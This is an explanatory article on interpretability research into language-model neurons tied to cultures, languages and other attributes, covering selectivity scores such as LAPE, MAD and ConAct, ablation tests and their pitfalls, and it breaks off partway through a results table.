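# Finding neurons tied to culture, gender and other attributes in language models

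## Neurons, attributes and the question of where a model keeps information

A language model computes its output in a long series of numerical steps, and the smallest of its internal quantities are called neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, look for neurons that are active mainly for one value of an attribute, such as Japanese text but not French, or questions about Ireland but not Kenya. They record every neuron's activity while the model reads labelled texts, switch off the neurons that stand out, and check whether the model gets worse specifically on that language, culture or group.

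*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. In one example, the researchers showed the model a photograph of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery, with a multiple-choice question, and it answered correctly. They then switched off 1% of the neurons they were studying, roughly 5,300 out of 530,000. The model gave the same answer when they chose these neurons at random, but picked a wrong option when they chose them for their link to a culture, using either of two scoring methods.

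The tilgul example doesn't show that the model kept its knowledge of the sweet in those 5,300 neurons. The neurons might carry the association between the picture and the sweet, or they might respond to anything Indian. They might also respond to a confound, such as the name of the country, that happens to appear with Indian questions in the test. Or the knowledge might be spread across a far larger set of neurons, and the team removed a part that the rest needed. The random draw is evidence against only one explanation, that losing any 5,300 neurons would have changed the answer. Tilgul is also only one question. Zhao and colleagues split the questions in its category (India, Marathi-speaking) roughly in half and identified neurons from those in the first half that the model answered correctly. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy on the 101 questions in the other half rose by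 4.0 points.

Does a general-purpose model keep information about a subject such as Indian sweets in identifiable neurons, even though nobody designed it to store that information separately? Answering this requires knowing what a neuron is, and the studies don't all use the word in the same way.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In BERT-base, an early and much-studied transformer, each vector has 768 numbers. A model that accepts images also turns them into vectors and processes these alongside the text.

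The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A layer doesn't replace the vector it receives. It computes something and adds the result, so that each token carries a running total through the model. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel: every component reads from it and writes back into it by addition. For one token at layer $l$,

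$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention heads and $f$ the output of the MLP block. After the last layer the model multiplies the total by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. In "The capital of Ireland is", a head at the last word can bring in information from "Ireland". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a wider hidden layer, applies a non-linear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back down. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that MLP blocks hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's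 parameters, though most research at the time looked at attention. Most of the search for attribute neurons takes place in MLP blocks.

Geva and colleagues also supplied the description that many later studies start from. Each coordinate of the hidden layer has an input vector, or key, which the model compares with the incoming vector, and an output vector, or value. The better the match with the key, the more of the value the model adds to the residual stream, so the block's output is a weighted sum of values. In the 16-layer model they examined, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 coordinates in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, no single coordinate favoured the token that the summed output favoured, which is an early reason for caution about attributing an answer to one neuron.

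### Which number is the neuron

In the older design each hidden coordinate has one activation, and calling it the neuron causes no trouble. Current models mostly use a gated design called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020; *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models that have it. Here each hidden coordinate $n$ compares the incoming vector $x$ with two input vectors instead of one:

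$$g_n = \mathrm{SiLU}(x \cdot w_n^{\text{gate}}), \qquad v_n = x \cdot w_n^{\text{up}}$$

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n g_n \, v_n \, w_n^{\text{out}}$$

The function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$ multiplies $z$ by a factor $\sigma(z)$ between 0 and 1. Its output is almost equal to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. In between, it dips to about −0.28.

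Zhao and colleagues record $g_n$, the gate's output after SiLU, and call it the neuron's activation. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, do the same and count a neuron as active on a token when $g_n$ is above zero. Under this definition of a neuron, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model has about 352,000 neurons and the 70-billion-parameter model has about 2.29 million. This is the usual definition in work on attributes, and "neuron" has this meaning from here on unless noted otherwise.

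The definition leaves out $v_n$, which can reverse the neuron's effect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, take the activation to be the product $g_n v_n$, since the product determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Suppose the gate comparison gives 2 and $v_n$ is −3. Then $g_n$ is about 1.76 and the neuron counts as active, but the product is about −5.3, so the model subtracts the output vector. If $v_n$ were +3, the recording would be the same, but the model would add the output vector. Gerstner and Schütze also found that in many neurons the two input vectors seem to stand for the same concept even though they are nearly at right angles, an arrangement they call double checking. An open gate in such a neuron shows only that one of the two checks has passed.

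The choice of definition matters less when switching a neuron off, because setting $g_n$ to zero also makes the product zero, whatever the value of $v_n$, and removes the neuron's whole contribution. Even when different neurons count as responding to an attribute under the two definitions, removing a neuron means the same thing under both.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, use a broader definition of "neuron". They count the gate coordinates of the MLP and the coordinates of the query, key and value vectors, which attention heads use to work out what to copy from where. "One per cent of neurons" therefore refers to a different set of components in their paper than in that of Zhao and colleagues.

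### Record, score, ablate

Most of the studies follow the same steps. Researchers first give the model texts labelled with the value of an attribute and record each neuron's activation on each token. Zhao and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly, reasoning that activations from failures add noise. Next, researchers use a formula to score how strongly each neuron favours one value over the others, and keep the highest-scoring neurons, often the top 1%.

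In the last step, ablation, the researchers run the model again with the chosen activations set to zero, without retraining it or changing anything else. They preferably use texts that they did not use for scoring. A drop in performance on the targeted language or culture is evidence that the selected neurons are tied to it only if performance on other languages or cultures stays roughly the same, and only if the drop is larger than when an equal number of randomly chosen neurons are set to zero. A single random draw may be unrepresentative, so Yamamoto and colleagues average over ten.

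Performance can mean accuracy on a set of questions. For running text the usual measure is perplexity, which expresses how badly the actual text surprises the model:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. If ablating neurons raises perplexity on French but doesn't change it on Vietnamese, those neurons mattered more for French.

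Researchers can also examine neurons without switching any off. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained probes to identify parts of speech and ranked neurons by the weight each received. In an English-input translation model, a probe retrained on only the top-ranked tenth of neurons tagged 89.1% of words correctly, but one retrained on only the lowest-ranked tenth still tagged 80.6% correctly. Information can be readable in many places, and a successful probe doesn't show whether the model itself uses it there.

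The logit lens can be used to interpret a neuron by its output. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to read the residual stream partway through a model, by applying the unembedding matrix early and seeing which tokens score highest. Applied to a single neuron's output vector, it gives a list of the words that the neuron promotes. Geva and colleagues had tried much the same method on their 16-layer model. They checked whether the top word for a neuron's output vector matched the word that followed the text which activated the neuron most. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. In the layers above, the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens also works poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and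 a small OPT model. A readable word list is therefore decent evidence about a neuron in the upper layers, but an unreadable one is hardly evidence at all.

Another difficulty is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation, superposition, holds that models represent more features than they have neurons. Geva and colleagues gave graduate students the 25 texts that most activated each of 160 neurons. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, although some of these surely overlap. Dalvi and colleagues list the ten words that most activate a "month" neuron in a translation model. Nine are months, and the tenth is "presidential". Switching that neuron off would remove its response to both, which someone relying on the label "month" would not expect.

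### Earlier work, 2017 to 2021

The three steps are older than large language models. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used them in *Network Dissection* to study networks that classify images. They collected pictures with labels for objects, parts, materials and colours, mostly down to the pixel, and with labels for textures and scenes that covered the whole image. Then they marked the regions where each unit was most active and measured how well those regions overlapped with each label. To test whether single units are special, they randomly rotated the coordinate axes of a layer. This mixes every unit with all the others but preserves the information, so a network built on the rotated layer can give exactly the same answers. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors, so in that network, at least, the individual units lined up with human concepts better than arbitrary mixtures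 did.

Two overlapping teams then applied the approach to language, using recurrent networks, the design that preceded transformers. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for neurons that recur across separately trained translation models. Zeroing the top 50 of 500 neurons lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. By changing one neuron, they could also turn a past-tense translation into the present in 67% of cases. Grammatical gender was harder to control. Changing five neurons had the intended effect only 21% of the time, and changing more did not help. The team suspected that gender is spread more widely than tense. Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar contrast between closed and open categories, with the months of the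 year in a couple of neurons and places spread over many. They already proposed looking for neurons behind "sensitive attributes like gender, race or politeness" as a way to reduce bias.

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) extended the search to transformers and to 1,641 concepts in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*. They treated every unit as a ready-made classifier and scored how well its activation separated sentences with a concept from sentences without it. Forcing 50 of GPT2-L's 414,720 units to be active was enough to make the model write about football. For most concepts, however, the contrasting sentences lacked the keyword, so a unit could score well by detecting the word. For 297 concepts, the contrasting sentences used the same word in another sense ("note" as reminder, "note" in music), and good single units were much rarer.

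In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in BERT-base tied to individual facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron's activation had raised the probability of the correct answer, and selected about four neurons per fact. Zeroing these neurons cut that probability by 29% on average. When they instead selected neurons by activation alone, again about four per fact, zeroing them cut it by 1.5%. The most active neurons were nearly as active on randomly chosen prompts. Zeroing the gradient-selected neurons had a larger effect, but most of the probability remained, which fits poorly with the idea that those neurons contained the fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls it ambitious to claim that MLP neurons store knowledge as well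 as capturing simple patterns.

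## Measuring how selectively a neuron responds to an attribute

A neuron that is very active on texts about Ireland may be just as active on texts about anything else. Dai and colleagues had the same problem when looking for neurons tied to facts. Studies of language and culture therefore compare a neuron's activity on one attribute value with its activity on the others, and turn the difference into a score. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen such scores, which often select different neurons. All of them are computed from activity alone, unlike the gradient-based scores that Dai and colleagues used.

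### Counting activations

Most of the scores start from the same count. Researchers run the model on all the texts labelled with culture $c$, count the tokens on which neuron $n$ has an activation $a_n$ above zero, and divide by the total:

$$P_n^{(c)} = \frac{\text{tokens in texts of culture } c \text{ with } a_n > 0}{\text{all valid tokens in texts of culture } c}$$

A neuron's conditional activation probability for an attribute is the share of valid tokens, in texts about that attribute, on which the neuron's activation is positive. If the texts about Ireland contain 20,000 valid tokens and the activation is positive on 6,000 of them, the probability for Ireland is 0.30. Valid tokens exclude padding (filler that brings short inputs up to length) and special markers. In the image-and-text models that Zhao and colleagues examined, they include the tokens that encode the picture.

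The cut-off at zero made most sense for ReLU, an older activation function that turns every negative input into zero, so a neuron is either on or off. SiLU doesn't switch neurons off this way, but its output always has the same sign as its input, so the count still measures how often the gate's comparison is positive. The count doesn't reflect the size of an activation, so 0.01 and 10 count the same.

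The amount of text behind the count varies widely. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia for each language. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used 10 million for each of six cultures. Zhao and colleagues had only 100 to 200 questions for most of their cultures and kept those the model answered correctly. For Japan, that left 39 of 101 questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22 in Pangea-7B, a multilingual model that also takes images. Guessing among four options would get about 25 right, so some of Pangea-7B's 22 correct answers were probably luck.

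### Four neurons and four scores

Suppose a model has four neurons and the texts are about three cultures. Neuron A fires often for cultures 1 and 2 and rarely for culture 3. B fires mainly for culture 1. C fires on almost everything. D hardly ever fires, and only on texts about culture 1. Each of four common scores ranks a different neuron first for culture 1 (in bold). Lower entropy means a neuron is more selective.

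| Neuron | Activation probability for cultures 1, 2, 3 | Raw probability | Deviation from mean | Entropy | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.58, 0.05 | 0.60 | **0.19** | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.74 | **0.25** |
| C | 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 | **0.95** | 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0** | 0.02 |

**Raw activation probability** is just $P_n^{(c)}$ for the target culture. It favors neurons that fire often, so it selects C here and would also select C for cultures 2 and 3. Zhao and colleagues included it as a baseline, and ablating the neurons it selected affected other cultures about as much as the target.

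**Deviation from the mean**, which Zhao and colleagues call MAD, compares the target culture with the neuron's average over all cultures:

$$s_n(c) = \left|P_n^{(c)} - \bar P_n\right|$$

A's average is (0.60 + 0.58 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.41, so its score for culture 1 is 0.60 − 0.41 = 0.19. B's average is 0.133 and its score is 0.167. A scores higher because its low value for culture 3 reduces its average, which puts cultures 1 and 2 both well above it, even though A barely distinguishes between them.

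Because MAD uses an absolute value, it can select a neuron for a culture whose texts rarely activate it. For culture 3, A scores |0.05 − 0.41| = 0.36, the highest score in the example, so MAD would select A as a culture 3 neuron. A neuron's inactivity can be informative, but setting the neuron to zero on texts where its gate is mostly shut may not change much.

Zhao and colleagues object to MAD for a different reason. They suggest that a large deviation from the mean may reflect a neuron's general variability rather than a link to one culture, because 12.3% of neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B have a standard deviation across cultures that is larger than their mean activation probability. This argument seems weaker than the example of neuron A. No neuron in that model has a standard deviation above 0.171, so the 12.3% must all have mean probabilities below that, and many of them may fire rarely, like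 neuron D.

**Entropy** is the basis of LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced for languages, and of CAPE, the same calculation for cultures by Namazifard and Galke. It first converts the probabilities into shares that add up to 1, then measures how evenly they are spread:

$$\tilde P_n^{(c)} = \frac{P_n^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} P_n^{(c')}}, \qquad H_n = -\sum_c \tilde P_n^{(c)} \log \tilde P_n^{(c)}$$

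B's probabilities add up to 0.40, so its shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and its entropy is 0.216 + 0.260 + 0.260 = 0.74. A's shares are 0.49, 0.47 and 0.04, which gives an entropy of 0.83. C's shares are almost equal, so its entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three cultures (the natural logarithm of 3). D ranks as the most selective because its share for culture 1 is 1, which gives an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value.

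Dividing by the total removes information about how often a neuron fires. D would get the same score if it fired on every token about culture 1 instead of one in fifty. Tang and colleagues therefore add an activity filter. They set a threshold at the 95th percentile of activation probabilities across all neurons and languages, and require a neuron to exceed it for at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the threshold was 0.515. They select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and assign each one to every language for which it passes the threshold.

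The filter removes D, as intended, but its threshold of 0.515 also removes B, whose highest probability is 0.30, leaving only A and C. A has the lower entropy, and its probabilities for cultures 1 and 2 (0.60 and 0.58) both pass the threshold, so it counts as specific to both. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which applies the entropy score to learned features instead of neurons, notes that LAPE treats shared neurons as language-specific whenever their entropy is low enough.

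The level of the filter varies somewhat between models. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used LAPE to look for neurons tied to programming languages. The 95th percentile was 0.531 in CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 in Llama 3.1 8B. They warn that LAPE is "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Zhao and colleagues add a step. They form a pool of low-entropy neurons up to five times as large as they need, then take those that fire most often for the target culture. If A and B were both in the pool, A would rank first, so this step brings back some of the weakness of raw probability.

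Another revision tries to build frequency into the score itself. According to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the neuron's highest activation probability from its entropy:

$$s_n = H_n - \lambda \max_c P_n^{(c)}$$

With λ = 0.341, the value the paper lists for Llama-3.1-8B, A and B are nearly tied, at 0.630 and 0.633. D is still lowest, at −0.007. The extra term is too weak at this setting to replace the filter.

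Entropy also becomes less sensitive to a preference for one culture as the number of cultures grows. Suppose B kept the same pattern over 25 cultures, the number in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, with 0.30 for one and 0.05 for each of the others. Because the 24 small values add up to 1.20, four times the large one, B's entropy would be 3.04, close to the maximum of 3.22. A neuron that fired equally often for 21 cultures and never for the other four would have almost the same entropy.

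**ConAct**, which Zhao and colleagues devised, looks only at a neuron's two highest activation probabilities:

$$s_n = P_n^{(\text{highest})} - P_n^{(\text{second highest})}$$

The score counts only for the culture with the highest probability, so the neuron can't be selected for any other. B scores 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, while A scores 0.60 − 0.58 = 0.02, C scores 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01, and D scores 0.02. ConAct needs no separate activity filter because the gap can't exceed the highest probability. In ablation tests, ConAct did better than the other three scores on two of the three models.

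ConAct's choice of B matches what most people would mean by a neuron for culture 1, but the example favors ConAct. A neuron with probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70 would also score 0.25, although it fires on most tokens about each culture. ConAct also can't find neurons that two related cultures share. If A responded to something that cultures 1 and 2 have in common, such as a religion or a cuisine, its score would still be close to zero.

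### The neuron as a classifier

Suau and colleagues start from whole texts instead of a pooled count. They represent each text by one number, the neuron's highest activation on any of its tokens. Then they rank all the texts by that number and compute average precision, which is high when the texts with the attribute come first:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N^+} \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{ranks of target texts}} \frac{\text{target texts among the top } k}{k}$$

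where $N^+$ is the number of target texts. Suppose two of six texts concern culture 1 and a neuron ranks them first and third. At rank 1 the precision is 1/1 and at rank 3 it is 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. A perfect neuron scores 1. With many texts, an uninformative one scores roughly the share of target texts in the set.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, adapted this to six languages, with 500 texts in each. They averaged each neuron's activation over all tokens instead of taking the highest, because they wanted neurons that respond consistently throughout a text. They kept the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons as well as the 1,000 highest, reasoning that a neuron whose activation drops whenever French appears is also tied to French.

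Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. One text in six is in the target language, so an uninformative neuron scores about 0.17. A neuron that ranked every target text last would be a perfect detector in reverse, but it would still score about 0.09. The two scores differ by less than a tenth of the scale.

Average precision needs a value for each text, so we can't calculate it from the four neurons' activation probabilities. Unlike the counts, it uses the strength of the activations. Neuron C fires on nearly all tokens whatever the culture, but average precision could rank it first if its activations were consistently stronger on texts about culture 1.

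The measure also allows an absolute cut-off. At 0.95, Suau and colleagues found a median of seven suitable units per concept among the 221,184 they examined in the model RoBERTa-L, counting only concepts for which detecting a keyword is enough. A 1% quota would have returned about 2,200 units per concept. *ExpertLens* (2025) also uses an absolute cut-off but tries values from 0.5 to 0.9. For some attributes, a cut-off may return no neurons.

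### Replacing zero with a percentile

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, keep the idea of counting but object to zero as the threshold, because negative activations may carry information too. They propose counting how often a neuron $n$ exceeds the 90th percentile of its activations $h_n^{(l)}$ in language $l$:

$$r_n^{(l)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(h_n^{(l)} > P_{90}(h_n^{(l)})\right)\right]$$

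Taken literally, this can't rank neurons, because every neuron exceeds its own 90th percentile about 10% of the time. A, B, C and D would all score 0.10 for every culture. Elsewhere Mondal and colleagues refer to a percentile of the "overall activation distribution", so they may have pooled many neurons to set the threshold. Pooling would give a usable ranking, but it would still exclude negative activations. They report a 90th percentile of 0.17 for English in Llama 3.1, and a threshold there would count only positive activations, and fewer of them than a threshold of zero.

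The neurons they selected with the percentile method overlapped little with those selected with LAPE, although both sets were supposed to be language-specific neurons of the same models.

### Which other values are in the comparison

Apart from raw probability and the percentile method, every score depends on which other cultures are in the set. Without culture 2, A's probabilities in the example are 0.60 and 0.05, and B's are 0.30 and 0.05. A then beats B on deviation from the mean (0.275 against 0.125), on entropy (0.27 against 0.41) and on ConAct (0.55 against 0.25). Adding a culture can lower a score. If B fired on 29% of tokens about a fourth culture, its ConAct score would fall from 0.25 to 0.01.

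A neuron's label can depend on which related languages a study includes. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three-quarters of those assigned to each. A study that included Swedish but no other Germanic language would probably have labelled many of these as Swedish neurons. With Danish included, "Scandinavian" or "Germanic" is a better description, and adding Norwegian, Dutch and German could change the label again.

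The same problem is likely to be worse for cultures, because a list of languages has fairly clear members and a list of cultures does not. Whether a study includes Ireland alone, Ireland and Britain, or seven Spanish-speaking countries depends largely on which questions its benchmark contains. The claim that a neuron is selective for Ireland is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which other cultures Ireland was compared with.

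Mondal and colleagues present their percentile method as a way around this, since it scores each language without reference to the rest. Without a comparison across languages, however, the score can't distinguish a neuron that responds to Hindi from one that responds to everything, which is why raw probability selected C. A better remedy is to choose the comparison set deliberately, include the languages most closely related to the target, and check whether the same neurons are selected when the set changes.

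### A quota always returns neurons

Most of these studies keep the top 1% of neurons by whichever score they use. This makes methods easy to compare because each one ablates the same number of neurons. However, the rule selects neurons even if none has a real link to the attribute. Shuffling the culture labels at random would remove any real link, but the scores would still differ slightly by chance, and the rule would still select about 5,300 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

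The selection quota therefore determines the total number of neurons found. Namazifard and Galke list 4,588 culture neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports 4,587 language neurons in the same model, selected with LAPE. The attribute and the texts were different, but both figures are 1% of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. How the quota divides among cultures can be informative. For instance, Namazifard and Galke found more neurons for Persian and Danish than for English.

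Kargaran and colleagues selected the same number of neurons for each language, about 400 at the default settings. But when they switched off growing numbers of the neurons selected for C# and Java, those two languages were not damaged much more than other programming languages. Both closely resemble several of the others, so they may have few neurons specific to them, which a fixed quota hides until the neurons are switched off.

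Sampling error is a bigger concern for cultures than for languages. It is tiny with 100 million tokens per language, but Zhao and colleagues had far less text and were looking for small differences. The average neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a standard deviation of only 0.015 across cultures. The four invented neurons vary much more. Neuron A's standard deviation is about 0.25, higher than that of any neuron in the three models Zhao and colleagues tested.

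Some of the selected neurons could be there by chance. For a rough estimate, suppose a neuron's share of active tokens varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over Japan's 39 questions, the sampling error would be 0.05/√39, or about 0.008, which is half the typical spread between cultures. Picking the most extreme 1% of 530,000 neurons then favors those whose scores this error has inflated. Rescoring with shuffled labels would show how high the scores get by chance, and scoring a second set of questions would show whether the same neurons reach the top 1% again.

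### What a count of positive activations leaves out

A positive activation doesn't show whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, since the up-projection $v_n$ can be negative. Measurements in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* suggest that $v_n$ is often negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate's output is positive about 25% of the time, averaged over neurons and seven languages. The product of gate and up-projection is positive 50% of the time, to within 0.002, in every layer.

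Counting how often the product is positive instead would not solve the problem. If the product is positive about half the time in every language, the activation probabilities are all near 0.5 and the entropy is near its maximum for almost every neuron. The product is closer to what the neuron contributes, but its sign barely distinguishes one language from another, so a useful score has to take its size into account.

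The count also leaves out the roughly 75% of cases in which the gate's output is negative. These outputs are small but not zero, and the up-projection can enlarge them. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) gives evidence that models use them. When the researchers set the activations of a particular group of neurons to zero only where the input to the activation function was negative, performance dropped sharply on grammar tests and less on other tasks.

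One alternative is to compare the whole range of activations. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* does this by drawing up a histogram of a neuron's activations for each language and measuring how much every pair of histograms overlaps:

$$S_n[k, k'] = \int \min\left(p_n^{k}(v),\, p_n^{k'}(v)\right) dv$$

Here $p_n^k(v)$ is the density of activation value $v$ in language $k$. An overlap of 1 means the neuron has the same distribution of activations in both languages, and 0 means the two distributions share no values. The method then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least. It assigns the neuron to the smaller group if even the most similar pair of languages, one from each group, overlaps very little.

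This could completely change how selective C appears. Its activation probabilities of 0.95, 0.93 and 0.94 are almost the same. But if its activations clustered around 3 for culture 1 and around 0.5 for the others, the overlap would be small and C might be the most selective neuron of the four. In ablation tests, neurons chosen by overlap did more damage per neuron to the target language than those chosen by LAPE.

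The overlap method also makes the word "selective" harder to interpret, because many of the English neurons it finds activate for other languages and are mostly inactive for English. In the three models for which the paper gives this breakdown, between 63% and 72% of the English neurons had a negative average activation on English text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English neurons averaged 0.05 on English and 0.69 on the other languages. These neurons do distinguish English from the rest, but calling them English neurons could easily mislead readers. The method also has the other difficulties, since it still depends on the comparison set and sets its threshold by percentile.

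### Attributes that show in only a few tokens

Nearly every token of a French text is in French, but a text about a culture may contain few words specific to that culture. A question about tilgul might name the sweet once in fifty tokens, and the rest would be ordinary English words such as "what" and "the". A neuron that fired on every such culture-specific word and on nothing else, like neuron D, would have an activation probability of 0.02. In models that take images, the denominator also includes the tokens that encode the picture, which lowers the probability further.

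Using the activity filter from language studies to find culture neurons is therefore questionable. It is demanding but reasonable to require a French neuron to fire on more than half of all French tokens, but a threshold that high would exclude any neuron that responds only to the names of foods, festivals or places. Zhao and colleagues kept the 95th-percentile rule when they applied their entropy score to cultures. ConAct has no filter, but it can't score D above 0.02 either, so both scores favour neurons that respond to something spread over many tokens, such as the general topic or style of a text.

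Taking the highest activation in each text, as Suau and colleagues do, has the opposite effect. Suppose every text has 100 tokens and firings are independent from one token to the next. D fires on 2% of tokens about culture 1, so the chance that it fires at least once in a text about that culture is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. It never fires in other texts, so it would be an excellent classifier, with an average precision of at least 0.87. B fires on 5% of tokens about the other cultures, so 99% of those texts would contain at least one firing, and only the height of B's peaks could separate culture 1 from the rest. Averaging over tokens instead, as Kojima and colleagues do for languages, would again give D's rare firings little weight.

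So D may be nearly useless or nearly perfect, depending on how the researcher combines the tokens. Even a high average precision wouldn't show that D responds to anything cultural, since a neuron that fires on the word "India" would score just as high. To find out, the researcher would have to look at which tokens D fires on, then remove the country's name from the texts and see whether D still responds.

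## From responding to mattering: testing neurons by switching them off

Neurons can respond reliably to something without affecting the model's output. Work on hallucination, in which a model gives a fluent but false answer, shows this clearly. *H-Neurons* (2025) trains a sparse classifier to isolate a small set of neurons whose activity signals hallucination. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied this method to five models and six subjects, including law and science. Within a subject, the classifier scored a hallucinated answer higher than a correct one about 78% of the time. But when they set the neurons to zero in three of the models, the share of hallucinated answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Tripling the activations had just as little effect.

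Researchers use ablation to find out whether neurons matter as well as respond. For a culture X, the argument has four premises:

1. The neurons respond selectively to X.
2. Switching them off makes the model worse on X.
3. Switching them off makes the model much less worse on other cultures.
4. The loss on X is not a by-product of general damage to the model.

The conclusion is that the model relies on these neurons for X.

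If removing some neurons harms only X, the model relies on them for X, however researchers found them and whether or not they respond selectively to X. Selectivity matters for the further claim that the neurons are important because of what they respond to, and researchers need to check it on texts they didn't use to choose the neurons.

To show that switching off neurons harms a model's performance on X, researchers need questions that weren't used to find the neurons, enough of them to rule out chance, and a comparison with switching off random neurons. They also need a model that does better than guessing before the ablation. Pangea-7B did no better than guessing on the test questions about Japan, so no ablation could have lowered its score by much.

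Two comparisons are needed to show that removing one culture's neurons spares other cultures. Removing the Irish neurons should reduce the model's performance on Irish questions more than on Kenyan ones. But performance on Irish questions might drop more easily whichever neurons are removed, so removing the Irish neurons should also reduce it more than removing the Kenyan neurons does. Testing for general damage to the model requires separate checks, which few studies of attributes include.

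### Removing culture neurons from three models

Zhao and colleagues made both comparisons for 25 cultures. Their questions came from CVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about photographs. Each question is labelled with a country and a language, such as Ireland and Irish, and CVQA has 39 of these pairs. The team merged the six pairs from India into one culture, and did the same with the four from Indonesia and the seven from Spanish-speaking countries. They treated each of the other 22 pairs as a separate culture. They used English translations of all questions and answers to avoid mistaking neurons tied to a language for neurons tied to a culture. They found the neurons with 5,178 questions and tested them with the other 5,196.

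The three models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Pangea-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B. Before any ablation, median accuracy across cultures was about 60% for Qwen and about 50% for each of the other two. For each culture and each scoring method, the researchers zeroed 1% of the neurons and tested the model on all 25 cultures.

Zhao and colleagues call it self-deactivation when they switch off the neurons found for the culture being tested, and cross-deactivation when they switch off those found for another culture. Their main measure of specificity is the difference between the two effects. They also report the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes. If switching off neurons turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate includes all twenty changes.

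The table gives averages over cultures. "Own" means self-deactivation and "other" means cross-deactivation. The methods are the four scores from the previous section. "Entropy" is the paper's version of LAPE.

| Model | Method | Accuracy change, own (points) | Accuracy change, other (points) | Answers changed, own | Answers changed, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ConAct | −5.52 | −0.64 | 12.6% | 4.3% |
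| | Deviation from mean | −4.64 | −1.31 | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| | Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| | Raw probability | +0.96 | +1.07 | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Pangea-7B | ConAct | −4.33 | −0.72 | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| | Deviation from mean | −4.20 | −1.34 | 13.6% | 8.8% |
| | Entropy | −0.74 | −0.37 | 6.5% | 6.2% |
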